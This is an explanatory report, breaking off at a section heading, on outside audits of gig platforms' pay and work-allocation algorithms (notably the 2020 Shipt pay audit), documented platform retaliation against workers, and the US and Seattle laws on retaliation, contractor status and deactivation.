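# Auditing platform algorithms: retaliation against workers and advocacy groups, and the reach of trade secret law

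## What is an algorithm audit, and what is at risk in publishing one?

An algorithm audit is a systematic test of what an automated system does, using data, experiments, code or documents. The systems discussed here belong to platforms, which are companies whose apps or websites match workers with jobs or show users content, largely by automated decision. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 audits, uses a somewhat narrower definition: "an empirical study investigating a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behavior", where "problematic" covers harms such as discrimination and exploitation. Some companies audit their own software, but the disputes discussed here arise over audits that outsiders carry out without the company's permission.

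Outsiders have plenty of reason to audit work platforms. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, and companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire them, assign their tasks, set their pay and dismiss them. The practice began in food delivery and ride-hailing and has spread to cleaning, care work and translation. Each worker sees only a small part of the result. An Uber driver in London knows what they earned from a trip, but the app does not show what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids drivers to ask. The driver also cannot tell whether a colleague would have earned more for the same journey. An audit combines what many workers can see, or gets the same information another way.

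### Where the evidence comes from

Auditors draw on five sources, and a single project may use more than one.

Workers' own records, such as payslips, trip histories and screenshots, are the most accessible source of data. Unions and worker organisations pool them across many people, usually with academics doing the analysis. *FairFare* (Calacci, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a web tool the researchers built with a rideshare union in Colorado. Forty-five drivers linked their Uber accounts, which provided data on 76,625 trips, and Uber's share of the fare averaged 30 percent. Organisers said the figures helped them pass a state transparency law, though the researchers caution that the organisers hoped to keep working with them and had little reason to be critical. *Gig2Gether* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets workers on different platforms pool their income,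 expenses and stories. The obvious weakness of pooled records is that they come from volunteers.

A data access request is a person's legal demand for a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. People in the European Union and the United Kingdom have this right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and drivers' groups there have learned to use it collectively. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed the files that Uber had returned to 258 British drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that files requests on drivers' behalf. Uber had removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly earnings reports, but the fares were still in these files. The researchers matched payments to trips by their timestamps to calculate Uber's cut. It had been a fixed 25 percent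 before Uber introduced variable pricing in 2023. Afterwards the median was 29 percent, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. The mean stayed at 25 percent, as Uber had maintained.

But the company decides how the files are built. For a year from February 2022, the field that had shown the passenger's fare apparently held something else, so Binns and colleagues had to leave that year out of their calculation of Uber's cut. Drivers are also using data protection law to sue, as well as to obtain evidence. In September 2026, Uber drivers launched a European class action claiming that the company's pay-setting system breached privacy law and pushed down their earnings (Booth, 2026, *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*).

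Academics who study search engines and social media mostly rely on scraping, which means automatically collecting data from a website or app. They often combine it with test accounts, or sock puppets, which are fake users whose age, location or habits the researcher controls. This lets the researcher trace any difference in what the platform shows these accounts to the trait that differs. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) reviewed 176 audits of online platforms in *WEIRD Audits?*. They counted 87 that scraped without simulating any particular user, 48 that scraped personalised results and 32 that gathered data from real users. Test accounts give the researcher control but are less realistic, since a fake profile imitates only part of how a person behaves. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) recommends observing real users for that reason.

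Reverse engineering means working out how a product functions by examining or testing it. Few unions have the skills in-house, and small technical groups do most of it. The best-known case in platform work concerns the delivery company Glovo and its Italian subsidiary, Foodinho. Claudio Agosti and Gaetano Priori, then at the research group Tracking Exposed, reverse-engineered the couriers' app. They posed as a courier, ran the app on a modified version of Android that exposed its hidden behaviour, and analysed the traffic it sent. The app was transmitting couriers' locations outside working hours, some of it to companies that Glovo's privacy policy did not mention. It also carried a rating of each courier that was not shown on screen, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo*. The rating's purpose remains unclear, because traffic analysis can show that a number exists but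 not what the company's servers do with it, and Glovo declined to comment.

In November 2024 the Italian data protection authority fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers, according to Eurofound (2024), the EU's agency on working conditions. In EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, the investigators credit their own work with uncovering the location tracking and the sharing of data with third parties. The article also calls for legal protection for people who use their method.

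The remaining source is material from inside the company, such as source code, specifications and internal messages. Journalists, regulators and litigants use it, and current or former employees sometimes supply it. It can reveal the rule itself, whereas the other sources mostly show the rule's effects. But it is scarce, and only one of the 176 studies that Urman and colleagues reviewed examined source code, which was already public. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that companies often treat code as a trade secret. Even with the code, many questions may remain unanswered. The social network X has published a large part of the software that ranks its posts, about 615,000 lines. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced that code backwards from the user's timeline and found 13 places where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting missing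 from the release.

Inside material can also be fake. In January 2026 a Reddit user claiming to be a software engineer who had just left an unnamed delivery company alleged that the company gave drivers a hidden "desperation score". Fortune (2026) reported that the post spread widely enough that DoorDash's chief executive denounced it. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* then described how the supposed whistleblower had supported the claim with AI-generated evidence.

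### The Shipt audit of 2020

Shipt is an American grocery delivery company that the retailer Target bought in 2017. At the time of the audit it contracted about 200,000 workers, whom it calls shoppers. Until early 2020 it paid them $5 per order plus 7.5 percent of the order's value, a formula that anyone could look up. A shopper earned $8.75 before tips on a $50 order.

Shipt then began moving shoppers to a new system, which the shoppers called V2, that set pay by estimated effort. Marketplace's *An algorithm determines gig workers’ pay — and they don’t like it* (July 2020) listed how busy the store was and how bad the traffic was among the factors. Shipt did not publish the new formula. Many shoppers said their pay had fallen, while Shipt said average pay was holding steady, and no individual shopper had the means to check.

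Some of them had started collecting screenshots of their pay histories, with help from Coworker.org, a non-profit that supports worker campaigns. Organisers typed the figures into a spreadsheet by hand, which took hours for a shopper with hundreds of orders. Dan Calacci, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked with them to replace this manual entry with the Shipt Calculator, a text-message service. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) gives the full account. The organisers preferred texting to a website because many shoppers had no computer. Shoppers sent in screenshots, and software extracted the value of each order, the pay, the tip and the date. Those who had contributed at least ten orders could text the word PAY to get back their average pay, how many of their orders V2 had priced, and what the old formula would have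 paid.

The app never indicated which system had set the pay for an order, so the researchers inferred it. They applied the old formula to every order. Where the answer matched what the shopper had received, they labelled the order V1, and otherwise V2. Two orders from their sample data show how this works. On 12 September 2020 a shopper delivered an order worth $170.03. The old formula gives

$5 + (0.075 × $170.03) = $17.75,

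and Shipt paid exactly $17.75, so the order counts as V1. On 28 September another shopper delivered a larger order, worth $187.55. The old formula gives

$5 + (0.075 × $187.55) = $19.07,

but Shipt paid $14.00. This is a V2 order, and the shopper lost $5.07 on it, or about 27 percent. The customer had tipped $21.05, so the shopper took home $35.05 in all and could easily have missed the cut.

By October 2020 the Calculator had received 5,684 orders from 201 workers. After removing doubtful readings and workers with fewer than ten orders, Calacci and Pentland had 5,271 orders from 140 workers, with 2,152 under the old formula and 3,119 under V2. Of those workers, 41 percent had taken a pay cut that Shipt had not announced (one passage of the paper gives 42 percent). Half of those whose pay fell lost at least 10 percent. They also tended to lose pay week after week, so good weeks did not make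 up for bad ones. The researchers found no link between the pay cuts and the state each person worked in.

Mean pay per order nevertheless rose, from $12.36 under the old formula to $13.58 under V2. Those means come from different orders, and larger baskets would have raised pay under either formula. A better comparison is between what V2 paid and what the old formula would have paid for the same orders. By that measure, the average worker gained $0.57 per order. The audit was therefore compatible with Shipt's statement, in Gizmodo's *Shipt’s ‘Effort-Based’ Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows*, that some orders would pay more and others less while average base pay stayed consistent. But the gains and losses went to different workers, which the average does not show.

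The 41 percent figure may not hold for all shoppers. The participants were volunteers who made up a tiny fraction of the workforce, and organisers had recruited them through worker forums during a campaign against V2. People who suspected a pay cut had more reason to send in their screenshots, so the true share could well be lower, and there is no way to tell from the data.

The screenshots also introduced errors, because the software sometimes dropped a digit when reading them. Turning a $16 payment into a $6 one, for example, looks just like a V2 pay cut. To limit such errors, the researchers kept only orders where the pay and the tip added up to the recorded total, which they describe as a partial fix. Their estimates of hourly pay, which put 35 percent of shifts below the state minimum wage, are even rougher because they had to guess working hours from delivery times.

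These problems affect the percentage much more than the individual cases. If a shopper's receipt really shows $14.00 for an order of $187.55, the cut can be calculated regardless of how that shopper came to take part.

The 2022 paper gives the project's final figures, but earlier ones still circulate. Coworker.org's report, *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020), counted 6,503 data points from 213 shoppers, while an interim analysis by Calacci, in *Bargaining with the algorithm*, used 3,475 orders from 94 shoppers. Both also arrived at 41 percent.

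The researchers needed nothing from inside Shipt, because they had a formula the company had made public and receipts that belonged to the people who sent them. They never worked out how V2 calculated pay, which they said was beyond the scope of their paper.

### What can follow publication

The workers who supplied the data usually have the most to lose. A platform can end their work by closing their accounts, which is known as deactivation. Deactivating someone for complaining, organising, investigating or publishing is retaliation. Shipt's shoppers knew of this risk well before the audit appeared. According to thevergetoday.pages.dev, one had told the news site Motherboard about being temporarily deactivated after criticising the company's new logo. A shopper who spoke to Gizmodo about the audit's findings withheld her surname for fear of reprisal. Such fears can change an audit's design.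 The FairFare team first planned to have drivers display a code that passengers would scan to report their fares. Calacci and colleagues dropped the idea after drivers pointed out that a single passenger's complaint might get them deactivated.

Most of these workers are classified as independent contractors. The law treats contractors as separate businesses, so these workers lack most of the protections employees have, including many of the rules against retaliation.

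Platforms can also obstruct data collection. Calacci and colleagues note that platforms have banned researchers' accounts and raised the price of access to their data. A company that controls an app can also stop displaying the figures an audit depends on. The usual legal basis is the terms of service, the contract that a user or worker accepts to use the platform, which commonly prohibits scraping and fake accounts. In the United States, a platform may also invoke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against unauthorised access to computers.

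A company may also sue over the findings themselves, claiming defamation or harm to its business. A suit meant to punish public speech through the cost of defending it is called a SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation). Many American states have anti-SLAPP laws, which let courts dismiss such suits early, before the defense becomes expensive.

A company may also claim that an audit took or exposed a trade secret, which is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Such a claim generally depends on how the information got out. The law forbids getting it by "improper means," which include theft, bribery and inducing someone to break a promise of confidence. The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016 lets companies bring these claims in U.S. federal courts and gives some whistleblowers immunity.

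Platforms regard their pay algorithms as secrets of this kind. Calacci and Pentland wrote that this limits anyone's ability to audit the algorithms, reverse engineer them or share how they are built. But their own study measured how V2 affected people's pay without ever seeing V2. Much of the law in this area depends on the difference between inferring a rule from the outside and disclosing confidential material. A shopper who publishes her own receipts and a researcher who compares them with a public formula are inferring the rule from the outside. An engineer who copied the V2 specification from Shipt's files and gave it to a union would be disclosing confidential material, even if the receipts had already suggested everything the union learned from it.

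Some of the other sources are harder to classify. The Glovo investigators examined an app that the company gives to every courier, but couriers must accept its terms before using it. The files Uber sent to drivers came from its internal systems, and Uber released them because the law required it to.

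## How do platforms retaliate against workers?

Most documented cases of retaliation by platforms began with a complaint or a strike, and few involved an audit. They are still the best guide to what contributors to an audit might face, because a platform could use the same methods to punish workers for sharing their data.

### Deactivations at Shipt

Vice's *Target's Delivery App Workers Describe a Culture of Retaliation and Fear* describes two shoppers who lost their Shipt accounts in the months before the 2020 audit. One of them, Ashley Johnson of suburban Seattle, tweeted in late October 2019 that Shipt had taken on so many shoppers that she had not had an order in weeks. She wrote that her weekly earnings from the app had fallen from $200 to between nothing and $25. About an hour later, Shipt emailed her that it had deactivated her account and that she could not reapply. The email, which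 Vice read, gave no reason, and Vice could not establish one.

In early February 2020, a Shipt shopper in the Midwest, who asked Vice for anonymity, criticised the company's new logo in a comment on the post announcing it. Later that day, a Shipt social media specialist emailed the shopper to suspend them from the company's Facebook group, and Shipt closed their account in a separate email sent within 15 minutes of the first. Shipt reversed the deactivation after the shopper sent a series of emails and threatened to sue. It called the deactivation a mistake and said it had misread the comment as "inappropriate" and "discriminatory".

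Shipt denied that feedback leads to deactivation, but its denial covers only criticism it considers acceptable. A spokesperson said the company does not "make deactivation decisions based on shopper feedback consistent with those guidelines", referring to the rules for its social media pages, which ask shoppers not to post anything inflammatory, rude or insulting. In the logo case, Shipt acknowledged closing an account over a comment it had misread, which is consistent with that denial. It made no such admission about Johnson, and the evidence in that case is the timing.

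Shipt also controlled some of the places where shoppers talked to each other. Its national Facebook group had more than 100,000 members, and moderators chosen by the company decided what appeared in it. One of the group's four rules was that members should keep "venting" between themselves and their friends. When a shopper replied to the logo announcement by asking about pay and tips, a moderator closed the comments. Another shopper, on the Gulf Coast, argued with a moderator about the decline of well-paid work and found a couple of days later that he was banned from his local group. Such a ban doesn't directly reduce a worker's income, but it cuts the worker off from colleagues, and workers often first notice that a pay formula has changed by comparing notes with each other.

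### Blocked accounts and a lawsuit in India

In April 2025 about 150 riders for Blinkit, an Indian app that delivers groceries within minutes, went on strike in Varanasi, where the temperature had reached 43°C. Riders had to stay logged in from noon to 4 p.m., the hottest part of the day, to qualify for their daily bonus. They wanted protection from the heat, fairer pay and a clearer explanation of how Blinkit calculated their pay.

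Blinkit blocked the accounts of around 150 workers, according to BOOM's *How the Blinkit protest in Varanasi exposes cracks in India's gig economy*. The riders' union told BOOM that about 120 regained access, but only after signing a promise not to engage in any "inappropriate work". Riders quoted by Sonal Choudhary, in *Workers allege pressure by Blinkit to unblock IDs*, said the document allowed the company to act against them if they protested again. Riders told Drishti Choudhary (2025), in *Sweat, surveillance, and silence*, that some also had to film themselves holding the signed document and send the video over WhatsApp. Mongabay India's *Gig work heats up, disaster body steps in with advisory* (2025) later reported that about 125 workers had been reinstated. One of those still waiting, a 46-year-old man, withheld his real name because he hoped to get his account back.

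These accounts come from riders and their union, and Blinkit had not answered Drishti Choudhary's questions when the article appeared. Even so, the link to the strike is stronger than in either Shipt case, because riders had to make promises about their future conduct. An ordinary rule about missed shifts might have blocked everyone who stayed away from work, but it would not explain those promises.

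Urban Company, India's largest home services platform, sued workers for protesting. On 20 December 2021, about 50 women who did salon and spa work through the app began a protest outside its office in Gurugram, near Delhi. The company planned to charge them up to 3,000 rupees upfront. One of the women said they would lose this money in any month when they completed fewer than 40 jobs. Those who opted out could work only from Friday to Sunday. The suit, filed on the second day of the protest, named four of the women. The Wire's *Urban Company sues workers for protesting against unfair labour practices* reports that the company asked for a permanent ban on demonstrations, rallies, peace marches and slogans on or near its premises, and for the police to disperse the protesters. According to a union representative, the company also complained that the women were making others join a WhatsApp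 group "to conspire against the company".

According to The Quint's *High Ratings, Low Earnings*, Urban Company argued that the protesters had used "unlawful means" to destabilise its business and had refused to leave. A company can reasonably ask a court to clear its entrance, but a permanent ban on peace marches nearby is a much larger request, and a workers' chat group has no bearing on whether the entrance is blocked.

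It is unclear how much the suit itself achieved. Only one of the four had received a summons by 22 December, when the protest ended. The union attributed the ending to an emergency order from the local authorities, while Deccan Herald's *In a first, Urban Company sues protesting women workers* reports that the women had no access to toilets and feared for their safety at night.

### Fewer and worse jobs

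A platform can also leave a worker's account open but offer them less work. In the clearest case, from Italy, this happened without anyone having to single out a worker. Deliveroo's riders there booked their work sessions in advance. As IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020) explains, an algorithm scored each rider for reliability and participation, and riders with the highest scores chose first.

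Three unions challenged the system, and at the end of 2020 the Bologna court found it discriminatory because the algorithm took no account of why a rider had been absent. mind (2021) reports that the court called the algorithm "blind" because it penalised riders who had gone on strike along with everyone else who had missed work. A striker could therefore lose the best sessions even though no manager had decided to punish anyone. The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000. In a statement carried by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*, Deliveroo replied that the booking system was optional and no longer in use.

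Other platforms ration work in similar ways. Isabel H., a Shipt shopper in Houston, told Human Rights Watch for *The Gig Trap* (2025) that a single one-star rating had cut her to two or three orders in a four-hour shift. She said the app offered her orders "nobody else wanted" and that it took her two weeks to recover. Some platforms list reduced access to work as a penalty. DoorDash's *Seattle Deactivations Policy and Fraudulent Use* lists "loss of access to certain opportunities" and deactivation among the consequences of fraud.

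This evidence shows that DoorDash's and Shipt's systems could send a critic worse jobs, and that the worker would notice only a slow week. It doesn't show that either company has done so on purpose.

### Monitoring and dismissal at Amazon

A company has to identify its critics before it can retaliate against them. In September 2020 journalists found a tool, left open on the internet, that Amazon used to monitor its Flex drivers, independent contractors who deliver parcels in their own cars. Vice's *Inside Amazon's Secret Program to Spy On Workers' Private Facebook Groups* describes how a "social listening" team copied posts from dozens of closed Facebook groups, sorted them into categories and sent corporate staff reports that included the drivers' full names. Drivers in different American cities ran 43 of those groups.

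Most of the categories were ordinary, such as faults in the app, and Amazon seems to have used many of the posts to fix problems. But one category was for drivers planning a strike or protest, and another was for drivers "being approached by researchers for their project/thesis". Anyone recruiting Flex drivers for an audit through those groups might therefore have appeared in an Amazon report before the audit started.

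Amazon confirmed that the tool was its own. It said one group in its delivery team had been trying to support drivers, that collecting posts from closed groups did not meet its standards, and that it had stopped. Vice did not report that Amazon had penalised any driver over a post. Drickey Jackson, a driver, has since sued Amazon for invasion of privacy and illegal wiretapping on behalf of at least 800 others. ThePrint reported that an appeals court let the case proceed in open court instead of private arbitration, without deciding whether the monitoring was lawful. According to Courthouse News, the posts in dispute include discussions of whether drivers had spoken to people researching Amazon's working conditions.

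Platform companies can also dismiss their employees. In April 2020 Amazon fired Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, two designers at its Seattle headquarters who had publicly criticised conditions in its warehouses. Amazon said they had repeatedly broken internal policies. Unlike most contractors, the two could bring a claim under labour law, and Amazon settled their case the following year.

### The reasons platforms give

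Platforms have to remove some workers because shoppers enter customers' homes and handle their payments, and drivers carry passengers. Shipt's *Why shoppers or drivers may lose access to the shopper app* lists theft, violence, harassment, drunkenness, account sharing and delivering alcohol to minors. Shoppers must also keep a customer rating of at least 4.7 and deliver at least 90 percent of orders on time. Shipt says that dedicated teams investigate before it acts, and it now has an appeal form. DoorDash also cites crime and failed identity checks as reasons for removing workers.

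Fraud is a real problem for platforms, but fraud controls also catch workers who say they did nothing wrong. In 2020 Instacart, another grocery delivery company, was fighting apps that used bots to grab the best orders before other shoppers could see them. It told Fortune (2020) that it had deactivated 150 shoppers for misusing the platform. In Vice's *We are devastated Instacart is deactivating workers and they don't know why*, a Seattle worker said Instacart had deactivated her, her partner and a friend because their accounts were "linked" to another one. None of them remembered opening a new account.

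Some of the listed grounds could apply to an audit. Shipt's include "unauthorized use" of trade secrets. In January 2021 DoorDash added a ban on scraping to its deactivation policy. The ban, as reproduced by EntreCourier, a blog for couriers, covers any "automated process" that copies data from the platform. A driver who runs a tool to collect their own pay records might well breach it, while one who takes screenshots by hand probably would not.

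No American platform is known to have deactivated a worker for contributing to an audit, including the Shipt audit. Glovo's suspension of couriers in Turin in 2019, which raises questions of trade secrecy, may come closer to such a case. The lack of known American cases is only mildly reassuring, because worker-run audits are still uncommon and there would be little for anyone to report if a platform deactivated a worker without giving a reason.

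### How common are deactivation and the fear of it?

The available surveys measure deactivation in general, not how often it is retaliatory. In 2023 Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas. Sixty-five said they were fearful or very fearful of deactivation. Forty had been deactivated at least once, and a third of those had received no explanation. Nearly half of the 40 said the company had eventually cleared them of wrongdoing. The sample was not random, so these figures cannot be generalized to all platform workers.

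NewsMeter's *Half of gig workers in Hyderabad face sudden ID blocking* (2025) summarises a field study in Hyderabad, which found that nearly half the workers had been suddenly blocked or suspended. Most had no formal way to complain.

Neither figure measures how often the platform was responding to criticism. The evidence on that question is qualitative. Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation* (2026) draws on interviews with dozens of taxi and delivery workers in countries including Kenya, India, Mexico and the United Kingdom. Workers said they worried that joining a protest or an organising effort could affect their access to work. The report does not give the number who felt this way. This fear can keep people out of an audit even if the platform has never retaliated, and general insecurity adds to it. A driver in Nairobi described suspensions that began at 24 hours, then lasted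 three days, then longer, until "you can be blocked completely".

### Why motive is hard to prove

A worker who loses an account after criticising a platform usually does not know why. The cause might be a fall in ratings, a breach of policy or a glitch, as DW noted in a report on Indian gig workers.

A glitch can look like a punishment, as it did for Sandra C., a Shipt shopper in Austin. On 23 November 2020 Shipt told her that more than 10 percent of her deliveries had been late and that she must take an online course. Her screenshots, which Human Rights Watch reviewed, showed one late delivery out of more than 60 that month. She took the course two days after the notice, but on 30 November Shipt deactivated her for not taking it. She had to repeat the course twice before the company reinstated her on 6 December, and she estimates that she lost hundreds of dollars. Nothing suggests that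 Shipt was retaliating, but many people would have concluded that it was if she had sent her pay records to the Shipt audit that autumn.

A decline in job offers is even harder to interpret, because there may be no single decision to dispute and the worker sees the same decline whatever the cause. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, points out that a worker can become less visible because customers' preferences have changed, demand has fallen, the worker's own profile has changed or the platform has intervened.

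Timing is often the only evidence a worker has, and its value depends heavily on the interval. Suppose that a platform deactivates 1 percent of its workers every month for reasons unrelated to anything they post, and that 1,000 workers criticise it online. About ten of them will lose their accounts within 30 days by coincidence:

1,000 × 0.01 = 10.

The number expected to lose their accounts within one hour of posting is

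10 ÷ (30 × 24) ≈ 0.014,

or about a 1 in 70 chance that it happens to anyone in the group. These rates are invented, and a company with Shipt's 100,000 workers may have far more than 1,000 critics. Journalists are also more likely to hear about the striking coincidences. Still, an hour is much better evidence than a month. It also helps to exclude another explanation, which is that the same trouble led both to the complaint and to the deactivation. A shopper with falling ratings might get fewer orders, complain about it and then lose the account because of the ratings. That could easily happen over several weeks, but it would not explain why Johnson's email came so soon after her tweet.

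Comparing similar workers can provide stronger evidence. If strikers lost their accounts while other riders with the same ratings and number of missed shifts kept theirs, the strike becomes the most likely explanation. For job offers, Wang suggests comparing similar periods and checking whether the platform recorded a rating correctly, using records that link each change in ranking to a date, a type of job and the work available at the time. Workers can collect some of this evidence themselves. According to Human Rights Watch, couriers in Scotland now track their orders, their pay and how the apps distribute work, with help from the University of Edinburgh. If couriers started such a record before a dispute, it would at least show when one courier's offers fell and whether other people's fell too.

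A platform's internal logs could often settle whether it retaliated. They might show when someone opened a review of the account, which rule was cited, whether software or a person made the decision, and what that person had looked at. If Shipt's records showed that a fraud review of Johnson's account began a week before her tweet, the case for retaliation would be very weak. A screenshot of the tweet attached to the file would make retaliation hard to dispute. The emails in the logo case inadvertently provided some of this evidence, because one of them came from the social media team.

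Logs would help less against a system like Deliveroo's, because they would show the software applying the same rule to a striker as to someone who had overslept, with no sign of hostility towards either. The Bologna court instead considered the rule's effect on strikers. It treated the rule as management's "conscious choice", a phrase Claudia Marà quotes in the magazine Social Europe, so the unions could win without showing that anyone at Deliveroo had meant to punish a strike.

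## Which laws protect workers, and whom do they leave out?

In the United States, protection against retaliation depends mostly on whether the law counts a worker as an employee. The main statute is the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) of 1935, which covers most private-sector employees, including those without a union. It gives them the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection" and forbids employers from punishing them for doing so. The National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, enforces the law.

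### Pay audits by employees

A joint pay audit would normally qualify. Employees who compare their pay are discussing wages, which the Board has long treated as protected. They must also act in concert, which means that they act together, or that one person acts for others or tries to get them to join in. If Shipt's shoppers had been employees, they would easily have met this condition when they sent their screenshots to a shared calculator to find out whether the company had cut their pay. An employee who checked only their own payslips and told nobody would probably not meet it.

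Employees do not usually lose the protection by publishing the results. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that employees may seek to improve their conditions through channels outside the workplace, such as appeals to legislators. But in a 1953 case, the Court let a television station fire technicians for disloyalty because, during a contract dispute, they had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes without mentioning the dispute. An audit report about pay is therefore much more likely to be protected than one that also attacks the company's groceries. Employees can also lose protection if they publish something they know to be false, or don't care whether it is true. They should not lose it for an honest error, such as a digit that software dropped while reading a screenshot.

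Motive is still hard to prove, but the Board's rules make it easier. Under a test the Board adopted in 1980, its lawyers have to show that the protected activity was a motivating factor in the dismissal. Their evidence can include the timing of the dismissal and signs that the employer knew of the activity and resented it. If they succeed, the employer must prove that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. The worker has six months to file a charge. Filing is free, and the Board's lawyers bring the case if they find merit in it. The usual remedy is reinstatement with back pay. The Board cannot fine the employer, so a company that wants to frighten other workers may be willing to accept that outcome.

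### The contractor exclusion

These protections do not cover independent contractors. Congress excluded them in 1947, three years after the Supreme Court allowed the Board to treat newspaper sellers as employees. A company that relies on the exclusion has to prove that it applies, and calling someone a contractor in the terms of service is not enough.

The test comes from the common law of agency, the judge-made rules on when one person works under another's control. The Board considers how far the company controls the details of the work, whether the worker has a distinct occupation, how much skill the job takes, who supplies the tools, how long the relationship lasts, how the company pays, whether the work is part of its regular business, and what kind of relationship the two sides believed they were creating. No single factor decides the case. For a grocery delivery app, the factors point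 in both directions, because shoppers use their own cars and choose their hours, while the company sets their pay, monitors their performance and can close their accounts.

The Board's members have disagreed about how to weigh these factors. In *SuperShuttle DFW* (2019), a Republican majority evaluated all of them in terms of the worker's opportunity to run a business. The agency's general counsel applied that reasoning to Uber the same year and concluded that its drivers were contractors. In *The Atlanta Opera* (2023), a case about make-up artists and hairstylists, a Democratic majority overruled *SuperShuttle*. It treated business opportunity as one consideration among several and asked whether the opportunity was real rather than theoretical. The test can change with the Board's membership, so platform workers planning an audit can't safely assume that they are employees.

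Massachusetts voters in 2024 and California's legislature in 2025 gave ride-hail drivers the right to unionise while leaving them classified as contractors. A driver in either state who joins an audit as part of a union campaign may therefore have a retaliation claim that a Shipt shopper in Texas would lack.

### Seattle's deactivation ordinance

Cities have instead regulated deactivation itself. Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance, which the council passed in August 2023, took effect on 1 January 2025. It covers delivery and other app-based workers, whether or not they are employees. It applies to companies with at least 250 such workers worldwide, according to *Ninth Circuit Upholds Seattle’s App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, a post on the law blog The Race to the Bottom. The ordinance leaves out ride-hail drivers, whom Washington state law covers.

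Under the ordinance, a company must give workers a written deactivation policy that is "reasonably related" to the company's "safe and efficient operations". The ordinance lists eight kinds of policy that fail this standard, including deactivation based solely on average customer ratings and, with exceptions, deactivation based on a background check. The item that matters most to someone who contributes to a pay audit is deactivation for statements about pay or working conditions, whether made to colleagues, the media or the public.

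Seattle requires companies to give workers 14 days' notice before most deactivations. The City of Seattle's *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights (ABWDR) Ordinance SMC 8.40 Notice of Rights* explains that the notice should identify the incident that broke the company's policy and include all the records the company relied on. Ashley Johnson, the Shipt shopper who lost her account an hour after a critical tweet in 2019, received no reason or records. She lived in suburban Seattle, so even today her rights might depend on how much of her work was inside the city.

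The company can skip the 14 days if the law requires immediate removal or if the worker committed "egregious misconduct". Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 126878* (2023) defines egregious misconduct to include assault, theft, fraud, cybercrime and intentionally causing economic harm to the company. A platform might argue that a damaging audit fits the last category. That argument would be strained against workers who publish their own receipts, given the item on statements about pay, but less so against a worker who ran a scraping tool that overloaded the app.

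The council found that many companies had no case-by-case human review of deactivations. The ordinance requires them to investigate fairly and to set up an internal procedure for challenging a decision. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance* advises workers to use that procedure within 90 days of receiving notice. Workers can sue once the company first responds to the challenge, or 14 days after submitting it if the company has not responded.

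The ordinance also bans retaliation. An "adverse action" includes offering someone less desirable work or limiting their access to jobs or bonuses, so the ban covers a quiet cut in job offers as well as a closed account. But it protects people who use their rights under the ordinance, according to Uber's *Seattle deactivations notice of rights*. Those rights clearly include challenging a deactivation, but they may not include publishing a spreadsheet of pay. A courier removed over an audit would probably do better to argue that the platform had no permissible ground for the removal than to claim retaliation.

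Until 31 May 2027, the city's Office of Labor Standards can check whether a company gave notice and handed over its records, but not whether its reason was permissible. It can investigate retaliation at any time, according to The Facts Newspaper. For now, a courier who says the company had no valid reason must find a lawyer, while one who says the company punished them for using the ordinance can go to the city.

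### The challenge by Uber and Instacart

Uber sued in December 2024, shortly before the ordinance took effect, and Instacart joined the case four days later. They argued that Seattle was violating their First Amendment right to free speech by forcing them to publish policies and dictating what the policies contained. They also argued that the phrase "reasonably related" was too vague to follow. Uber said in a statement to Legal Newsline that the ban on deactivating couriers solely for their ratings kept problematic couriers on the platform longer and harmed thousands of orders.

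A federal judge refused to block the ordinance, and a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld that refusal on 4 March 2026 in *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026). The majority held that the ordinance regulates conduct, namely unwarranted deactivation, and that any effect on speech is incidental. It described the relationship between platform and courier as a business agreement with no significant expressive element. The majority added that even if the ordinance did regulate speech, it would be commercial speech, which the government has more freedom to regulate, and the ordinance would still be upheld.

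All three judges rejected the vagueness argument. Judge Mark Bennett dissented on the speech question. He thought that requiring a deactivation policy compels speech, that the companies had raised serious questions, and that the lower court should reconsider the case. The majority reasonably answered that the companies need to give their policies only to their own workers and may add that the city required the policies. But the panel was deciding only whether to block the ordinance while the case continued, so the companies could still win at trial.

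Uber and Instacart also asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling. Morse (2026), in *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*, reported on 8 June that Seattle had urged the court to refuse. No public report of a decision has surfaced, so the panel's ruling should be treated as good law that might still change.

The First Amendment gives a courier no equivalent claim against Uber. It restrains governments, so a private platform that closes an account over a critical post does not violate it. To challenge the closure, the worker needs a claim under a statute or a contract.

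### A test of the ordinance against DoorDash

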